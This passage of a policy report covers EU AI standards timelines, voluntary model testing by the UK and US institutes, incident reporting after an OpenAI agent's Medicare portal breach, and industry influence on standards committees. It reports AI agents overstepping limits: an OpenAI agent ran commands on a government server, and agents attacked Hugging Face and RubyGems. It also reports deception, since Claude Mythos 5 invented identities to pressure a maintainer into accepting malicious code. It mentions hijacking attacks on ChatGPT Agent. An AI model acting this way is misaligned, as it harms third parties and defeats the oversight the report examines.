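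National enquiries ran at different times. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments from 10 May to 9 July. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which offers the draft in German and English. DIN had withdrawn an earlier English-only edition, so translation may explain the later date.

EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. If prEN 18228 takes as long, the Commission would cite it around April 2027 if counted from the end of the Finnish enquiry period, or August 2027 if counted from the end of the German one. Providers would then have between four and eight months to apply it before the first high-risk duties begin. Enough objections at the enquiry could delay the citation and use up that time.

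The delay also affects companies that want to adopt EN 18286 now. Its enquiry draft referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard, prEN 18228, for more information on fundamental rights, but prEN 18228 was then only a working draft. These companies may have to adjust their procedures when that standard is published.

### The Code of Practice took nine months

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models took much less time to write. The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. It had appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they wrote the text. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and governance within companies.

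The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, with a round of comments and meetings after each. They delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening meeting and ten weeks after the AI Act's target date of 2 May.

The chairs could work quickly because they did not need consensus. Participants could comment but didn't vote, and the chairs settled disagreements. The chairs also worked from a finished law and wrote for a small number of companies. JTC 21 had neither advantage, and its standards have to suit products as different as recruitment software and lifts. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much time the committee's voting procedure adds.

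The Code has a lower legal status, with no presumption of conformity, because it went through a simpler procedure. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Frontier developers will probably rely on the Code for years. If the Commission had requested standards that month and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in about March 2030.

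### NIST's zero drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to speed up the start of the formal procedure. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, NIST collects suggestions from anyone interested and writes a preliminary text. It then offers the text to a standards body, which develops it through its normal process. NIST chose the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems, as early subjects.

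A zero draft could help because a committee that starts with a reasonable text can skip much of the argument over structure and vocabulary. People who cannot commit to years of committee meetings can also comment on the draft. However, some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that they were sceptical of consultation schemes like NIST's because they thought only full participation would give them meaningful influence.

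Also, a zero draft saves time only before the enquiry. For EN 18286, almost a year passed between the opening of the enquiry and the citation. An excellent first draft might reduce comments, but the national bodies would still need time to consult their members, and the Commission would still need time to review the result.

### What 50 standards experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi held their 50 interviews to find out whether formal standards bodies can deal with advanced AI at all. They chose people who wrote standards for the formal bodies, people who worked for competing organisations such as business consortia, and people who used standards in government or companies. They relied on interviews because standards bodies publish very little about who proposes and drafts their documents.

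The mix of interviewees mattered because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

The study focuses on standards against harmful bias in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and does not claim that this case represents all of AI safety. The interviewees thought standards could play some part but described four problems: companies have weak incentives to adopt them, some affected groups can't participate fully in writing them, the subject involves disputed values, and it changes quickly.

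Standards bodies are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, which is difficult when people disagree about what is fair. For example, under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to deploy a standard based on this rule. An ISO/IEC report avoids the dispute by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and leaving fairness aside.

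Speed is a problem because ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Wider participation can add to the delay. Interviewees described newcomers who reopened questions the group had nearly settled. One estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is longer than ISO's shortest schedule.

Formal bodies have quicker procedures. For example, an outside organisation can write a "publicly available specification" and submit it to ISO for approval. Roberts and Ziosi object that this is still slow compared with AI development, and that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the specification in their own interest.

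Another option is to replace the formal standards bodies altogether. This happened with the internet, where newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded after ISO's attempts had largely failed. But internet companies needed common standards to connect their networks, and AI developers have no such incentive to agree on safety rules. The formal bodies already have links to governments and certifiers, which can put some pressure on developers.

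Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that formal bodies standardise well-established "trailing-edge" matters, especially processes and management, while business consortia and government AI institutes write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, such as methods for testing the newest models. For example, a formal standard could require a company to evaluate its model, and the company could do so using benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons.

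JTC 21's record since then supports this recommendation. The first standard it completed for the AI Act covered quality management, a subject with decades of precedent in other industries. The drafts on datasets, bias and trustworthiness took longer. This pattern fits Roberts and Ziosi's argument, though one committee is limited evidence.

The recommendation is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because little about it is settled. If formal bodies keep to established matters, the institutes and consortia will write most of the rules for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Roberts and Ziosi found that ties between the standards bodies and the government institutes appeared weak. Consortia also lack the procedures that give formal standards much of their authority, and their members may include the companies whose models are to be tested.

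### Drafting times and model releases

When the Commission sent its request in May 2023, OpenAI's leading model was the two-month-old GPT-4. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, all before the enquiry on EN 18286 opened. That is about one major release every ten months. At that rate, OpenAI would release nearly two major models during an 18-month ISO project and three or four during a 36-month one. Competitors also release models in between, so the most capable model on the market changes more often.

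How much this gap matters depends on what the standard covers. A rule that a named person must approve changes to an AI system works as well for GPT-5 as it did for GPT-4. Instructions for testing a model go out of date much sooner. The o1 model uses extra computing power to reason before it answers, so its score can depend on how much reasoning the tester allows. A test method written in 2023 would probably have had no instructions for setting that amount, so two laboratories could have followed it correctly and reached different results.

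Many people who work on standards accept that their methods are under strain. David Bell of the British Standards Institution told a 2026 conference that AI was testing the system "like nothing else ever has" (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). At the same conference, Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good".

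### Ways to keep a standard current

One remedy is to separate the lasting duty from the test method. The standard could require developers to test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, and refer to a separate method that a technical body updates every few months. The US executive order of June 2026 is similar in that officials can change its classified benchmarks without amending the order.

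This structure is legally awkward for a harmonised standard. A standard can refer to one dated edition of a test method or, with an undated reference, to whichever edition is latest. Because a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law, an undated reference would in effect let an outside technical body change the law without a public enquiry or a review by the Commission. A dated reference avoids this problem, but the test will become outdated.

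As a workable compromise, the Commission could approve each new edition of the test method. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption, so two or three updates a year might be possible if the technical body drafted quickly. EN 18286 doesn't serve as a trial of this idea because its enquiry draft has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply to follow the standard.

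Expiry dates would push standards bodies to revise their standards. ISO already limits its publicly available specifications to three years, which it can extend once by another three. It must then convert them into another kind of document or withdraw them. But if a harmonised standard expired before its replacement was ready, providers would lose their presumption of conformity through no fault of their own. JTC 21's missed deadlines suggest this could easily happen. The EU could reduce the harm by letting providers use an expired standard as ordinary evidence of compliance, without the presumption.

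Scheduled reviews are the mildest remedy, and ISO already reviews its standards at least every five years. At its earlier rate, OpenAI would release about six major models in that time, so AI standards would need to be reviewed much sooner. A serious incident or a new type of model could also trigger a review. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code of Practice, particularly as standards emerge, and the office does not need a vote of national bodies to start one.

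Separating the duty from the test is the most promising of these remedies, because the test can then change while the rest of the standard stays in place. An expiry date or a review only sets when the committee starts revising, and the revision could take another 18 months or more.

### What speed costs

Some ways of saving time carry very little risk. The secretariat's slides mention shorter administrative processing and extra resources, neither of which takes a decision away from anyone. The new calendar also sets strict time limits for dealing with comments, which is slightly riskier because a difficult objection may need longer than the limit.

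The boards also saved time by postponing other work. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering proposals with no direct link to the Commission's request, though they acknowledged that some met a market need. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) says the pause will last until the enquiries on the requested standards are complete. JTC 21 may therefore finish those standards sooner but start late on problems that nobody foresaw in 2023.

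Skipping the formal vote and shrinking the drafting group are more serious shortcuts, because fewer people will have agreed to the text. That would matter little for an ordinary voluntary standard, but a harmonised standard may determine how well the public is protected from, say, a biased recruitment tool. Part of the case for giving a private committee that power is that its procedure is open.

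On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request covers the whole process, including the shortcuts, so restoring the formal vote would not be enough to satisfy it.

But a slow procedure can lose legitimacy too. White reports that some European organisations say they cannot comply effectively with the AI Act without the standards they were promised. The Omnibus also makes people who apply for jobs or loans wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Few of these applicants have any say in JTC 21, whichever procedure it uses.

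A committee can also reach agreement sooner by leaving out the most disputed question. According to DIN, prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". National bodies can approve that text without agreeing on how much risk is too much, which each provider will have to decide for itself.

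## How do developers and regulators deal with each other around a model release?

Regulators can judge a developer's decision about acceptable risk only if they know roughly what the developer knows about its model. Developers share some of this knowledge voluntarily before release, and the law requires them to disclose more at release. Some of it comes out only after something goes wrong.

### Voluntary tests before release

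The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, then under another name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The full texts of these agreements are not public, so outsiders must infer the terms from accounts of individual tests.

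OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts received early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI got past OpenAI's other protections, which had at first seemed to make these flaws useless, by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time.

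An institute may also test a less restricted model than the public gets. In cyber tests in the summer of 2026, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A test with the filters on partly measures the filters, which a determined attacker may get around. Switching them off shows what the model itself can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get from it.

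The institutes appear to design their own tests. AISI, for example, decided to give the models internet access in its cyber tests. But the developer decides whether to submit a model, which version to submit and how long before release to submit it. These decisions can matter more than the choice of tests, because even an institute with excellent tests will miss a lot if it has only three days to run them.

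The findings go to the developer, which can fix the problems, and the institute can publish at least some of them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that on 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. The institute reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found that in ten, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the code was not accepted.

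AISI published its findings on 4 August, acknowledging that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour and saying it had found no evidence of real-world harm. In October, Anthropic published an assessment alongside a second AISI report and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The agreements evidently allow the publication of findings that embarrass both sides. Without the agreements' texts, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may ask an institute to withhold other findings.

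Neither institute can delay a release, because the agreements are voluntary and the US executive order of June 2026 does not authorise mandatory preclearance. A government that wants to stop a model must rely on a different law. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials found a way around their safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic then took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks.

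### AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what a published evaluation can establish. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the results AISI published in May.

AISI tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model tries to attack. The model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

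Three successes in only ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, assuming the attempts were independent. The evaluation therefore shows that the model can complete Cooling Tower but gives only a rough idea of how often.

The institute also estimated that AI cyber capability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. To compare models fairly, AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments and expects recent models would do better with a larger limit. The published figures therefore probably understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

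About a month after the launch, AISI ran these tests on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which outperformed the earlier one. A single test before release would have been out of date within weeks. If an agreement covers only the first version of a model, the developer can release a considerably more capable update that nobody outside the company has examined.

### Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute

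Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK's AISI access. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release tests of a model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites a Financial Times report. Similar organisations in the United States did get access.

Anthropic declined to comment on the decision and has not given a reason for it. At the launch, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* adds that Anthropic limited the model to a small number of vetted organisations, all in the United States for now. That explains why British companies could not use the model, but not why a government tester that had examined earlier Anthropic models also had to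 wait.

Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Nobody has confirmed this, but it became more plausible later that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them.

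A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September. Either the US authorities had finished with Astra in time, or the policy is less uniform than the official claimed.

Voluntary testing therefore depends on the developer and, in practice, on the developer's home government. The United Kingdom had no legal power to require testing. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq says the case exposed the limits of the British approach. It adds that a parliamentary committee wants to establish AISI in law and that OpenAI has suggested giving the institute a central role in any new UK rules.

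A statute could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. Such a law might have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there, and it could not override a US order that forbade sharing. Developers have let AISI run their models without some of the usual safeguards, and they might cooperate less if testing were compulsory and the results could lead to a penalty. But a country that relies on voluntary cooperation can lose access to the models it most wants to test. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology. The company offered a much wider group of users Fable 5.1, which was built on the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

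Other countries have less access to unreleased models than Britain does. Anthropic's agreement with Singapore's government covers evaluation, testing standards and incident response but gives Singapore no priority access to these models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

### The documents due at release

The first EU filing can be due long before a model's release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans its computing budget in advance may know before training begins that its model will reach the threshold.

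A signatory to the Code of Practice normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts such a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the systemic risks the company assessed, the results of its evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The public sees much less, mainly a summary of the training content and, where necessary, a shortened version of the report.

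In California, the main document is a public report that SB 53 requires at release, which must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. By default, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. These summaries matter because a model can cause problems inside the company months before anyone outside can use it.

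Officials do not approve any of these documents before release. The AI Office may read a model report and disagree with its conclusion, but by then customers may already be using the model.

### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission can compel developers to answer questions after a model's release. It began sending requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

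The Commission can ask for the technical documentation that every provider must keep, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It may begin with a "structured dialogue", a less formal exchange in which the company can explain its methods. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can get access to the model through its programming interface or source code.

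Unlike AISI's access, this power does not depend on the company's goodwill. However, officials have to know what to ask for. For example, a request for a released model's evaluation results would not reveal an accident that happened while the company was testing a different model.

### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent caused such an accident during an internal test, and the Australian government did not hear of it for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

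OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

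The agent retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also said that the agent's contacts with other Australian government sites appeared "entirely normal". That description is too generous, because the later documents record the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

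OpenAI did not notice any of this at the time. It discovered the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August.

Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The company had not yet formally told his government, which it did at 2:42 am on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email.

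OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the incident and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later conceded it should have been much faster. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated an earlier apology and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Kwon has also said that staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

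### What the reporting rules would have required

The EU Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Under the Code and both state laws, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident.

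The table applies the EU, California and New York deadlines to the Medicare breach, assuming OpenAI first knew of it on 12 August. OpenAI may have known earlier, which would make the deadlines earlier too.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Who receives it | Does it cover the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | State authorities | Probably not |
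| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | The EU's AI Office | Doubtful |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| OpenAI's own practice, as stated in October 2026 | "Immediately", once confident | No fixed date | The affected organisation | Yes |
| Actual notice | 29 days | 10 September | Services Australia's public inbox | |

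OpenAI would have missed all three legal deadlines, but probably none of them applied. California's narrow definition mostly requires harms that the breach did not cause. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but nothing published about the Medicare agent suggests that this happened. The same is probably true of New York's similar law. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the incident involved an internal model and a server outside the EU.

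Even a timely report would have gone to an office in California, New York or the EU. None of these rules requires a developer to notify the owner of a computer its agent broke into. The officials who received the report might have warned Australia, but that would have been up to them.

A reporting deadline would also have removed less of the delay than the public anger suggests. The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took nine to pass the message upwards. New York's rule, the strictest of the three, would have brought the notice forward by 26 days. Developers would have to watch their agents more closely during tests to shorten the time to discovery, which was the longest part of the delay.

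Such monitoring has to cover how an agent works as well as what it produces. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, made this point about testing in general to The Straits Times. If OpenAI had scored the Medicare agent only on its answers about medical spending, the agent could have scored higher by successfully breaking in.

### The rapid review's 18 recommendations

The Australian government commissioned a "rapid review" in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The prime minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose staff had overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half. The government did not release the findings, so outsiders cannot check what the reviewers concluded about the agencies that took part.

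The Australian review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it more firmly, telling reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly states. A duty would have to come from the planned legislation.

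The fourth recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use certain cybersecurity information that a company discloses. A parliamentary committee had recommended in October that the government expand these protections, but Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement of the new law did not mention them.

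The review also asked officials to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Existing law did not lead to a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to stop companies from arguing that they did not know what their systems might do.

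The two proposals conflict. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet, but one promised protection might report serious negligence to escape the consequences. A workable law would probably protect the report itself while letting prosecutors use evidence they obtain elsewhere.

### What each side knows, and why developers hold back

Developers have logs of what their models did in training and testing, including models they never release. They also know how a model was trained, which safeguards failed in earlier versions and when they plan to release the next one. Regulators have to rely on developers for nearly all of this information. Australian officials could study the traces on their own server, but they could not have known what OpenAI had asked the agent to do.

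Governments know some things that developers don't. An institute that tests several companies' models can compare them. In the July incident, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic could count only those by its own model. Government testers may also know from classified intelligence which attacks hostile states are attempting. Services Australia was better placed than OpenAI to say what the files on its own server contained.

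Some of the reasons for holding back are reasonable. An early report may be wrong, and a detailed one may help attackers exploit a flaw before the owner has fixed it. Lehane said some governments want a deep analysis before they hear of an incident, and others want to know at once. The Code of Practice largely resolves this by asking for a short first report, with details to follow. OpenAI could have told Australia in August that it suspected a breach and was still checking.

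A company that decides for itself what counts as an incident will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew in the spring that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

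On 16 September, OpenAI published criteria for reporting AI misbehaviour, along with six reports. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says the company will now report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, even if nobody was harmed. This is broader than California's legal duty. But OpenAI said the six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often models misbehave. The reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI says it lets affected organisations decide whether to be named, which may explain the omission.

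The existing reporting deadlines also discourage developers from looking for incidents. They start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs never has to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking, and it received far more criticism than if it hadn't looked. Protecting companies that report honestly would reduce this penalty, and requiring them to monitor internal tests would make it harder to avoid discovering incidents.

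The Australian parliamentary committee proposed that independent experts work inside the leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. An expert with access to OpenAI's records could have alerted Australia in mid-August. The expert would have needed a monitoring system that flagged the break-in to catch it during June, and OpenAI did not notice it until its review.

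## How far do developers shape the standards that will bind them?

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, so governments and standards bodies ask for their help when writing rules. That help can make a standard more accurate, but it can also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or the regulators towards its own interests and away from the public's. Outsiders often struggle to tell the two apart, because a change that a company wants may also benefit everyone.

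### The means of influence

The most direct way for a company to shape a standard is to have employees on the committee that writes it. They can propose text, object to other people's text and help decide how their national body votes. Consultations involve more people but give each of them less say. The EU's AI Office received 430 submissions on the Code of Practice, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

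A company can also draft a law and offer it to legislators, or spend money to elect legislators who share its views. The US political fund Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

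Governments also recruit technical staff from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute hired its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Such recruits bring knowledge that a ministry lacks, and they no longer work for the companies they examine.

The European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, still chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. Siemens lobbied to take products covered by the EU's machinery rules out of the AI Act, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. Snabe's unpaid post runs until the end of March 2027, and he is to write a report on AI infrastructure and industrial uses of AI. After NGOs complained, the European Ombudsman began to examine how the Commission had handled the possible conflict of interest. The Commission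 has defended the appointment by saying that anyone will be able to read and criticise the report.

Finally, a company can influence a rule without lobbying anyone, by deciding for itself what a vague law requires.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine information management. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, or would tilt regulation towards some goals at the expense of others.

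The study records a small group's opinions about one country, so it cannot show that a company changed any particular rule. But if the experts are right about agenda-setting, counting committee seats will miss much of the industry's influence.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who write Europe's AI standards in their joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues had described as members. By January 2025 it had found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

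The group acknowledges most of the method's limits. It relied on what people wrote about themselves and could not confirm every membership. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list misses at least 57 of them. If the true total was 200, the corporate and consultancy share could have been between 39% and 68%. The group was too confident in seeing no reason to assume a bias in who reports a membership online, because consultants win clients by advertising their expertise and so may be easier to find.

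The European Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share of participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still provided the majority. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics, but that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 had launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not say how many experts had replied.

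The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants in its sample as independents, 62% of the sample would have come from outside the corporations. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays for the work, and JTC 21 does not require consultants to make that public.

A head count is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the subject and at most five write the standards. More than half of the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified in JTC 21 worked for European companies, but most of these companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

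The national bodies hold the votes, and a multinational can join one in every country where it has an office. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. One expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Delegation leaders had to present the position their national committee had agreed, which limited what they could do alone, but the committees themselves lean towards industry. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 listed Dutch members came from industry.

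### The attempt to use ISO/IEC 42001

Developers' seats on standards committees matter only if they change the text of the standards, and the best-documented request in JTC 21 largely failed. Large American companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing JTC 21's work on quality management.

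ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation. A company following it could weigh harm to people's rights against its own lost profit, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and depart from it where necessary, but eventually wrote EN 18286 instead.

The companies lost the main argument, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted delays in JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has published evidence that they planned this. Whatever its cause, the delay shows that participants can affect a standard's timing even when they cannot determine its content.

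### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The online platform for JTC 21 shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct forbids participants who use information from a meeting to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. It therefore considered that the Court of Justice's ruling on free access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts or minutes, and that disclosing them would harm the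 commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude AI providers and their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but a weak reason not to name their employers, since the British, French and Dutch standards bodies already publish who sits on their national AI committees and companies still take part.

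The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) is a letter from Teresa Anjinho to the Commission's president. She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and tries to include different groups, but she considered the question of transparency unresolved. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. Her November request for more transparency followed from this inquiry. She takes no position in the letter on whether companies dominate the committee, which would be hard for anyone to determine without the participants' names and employers.

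### Access to the drafters of the Code

Developers had less formal power over the Code of Practice, because independent chairs wrote it and participants had no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory instead complained about access, because model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs while other participants did not. The group repeated the complaint in *Coded for Privileged Access*, which argues that large technology companies weakened the rules for advanced AI.

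Separate workshops can serve a legitimate purpose. The chairs had to find out what developers could test, and a company might not discuss this frankly in front of hundreds of people. But a company can also use the private meeting to ask for a weaker duty, and no one else in the process can respond.

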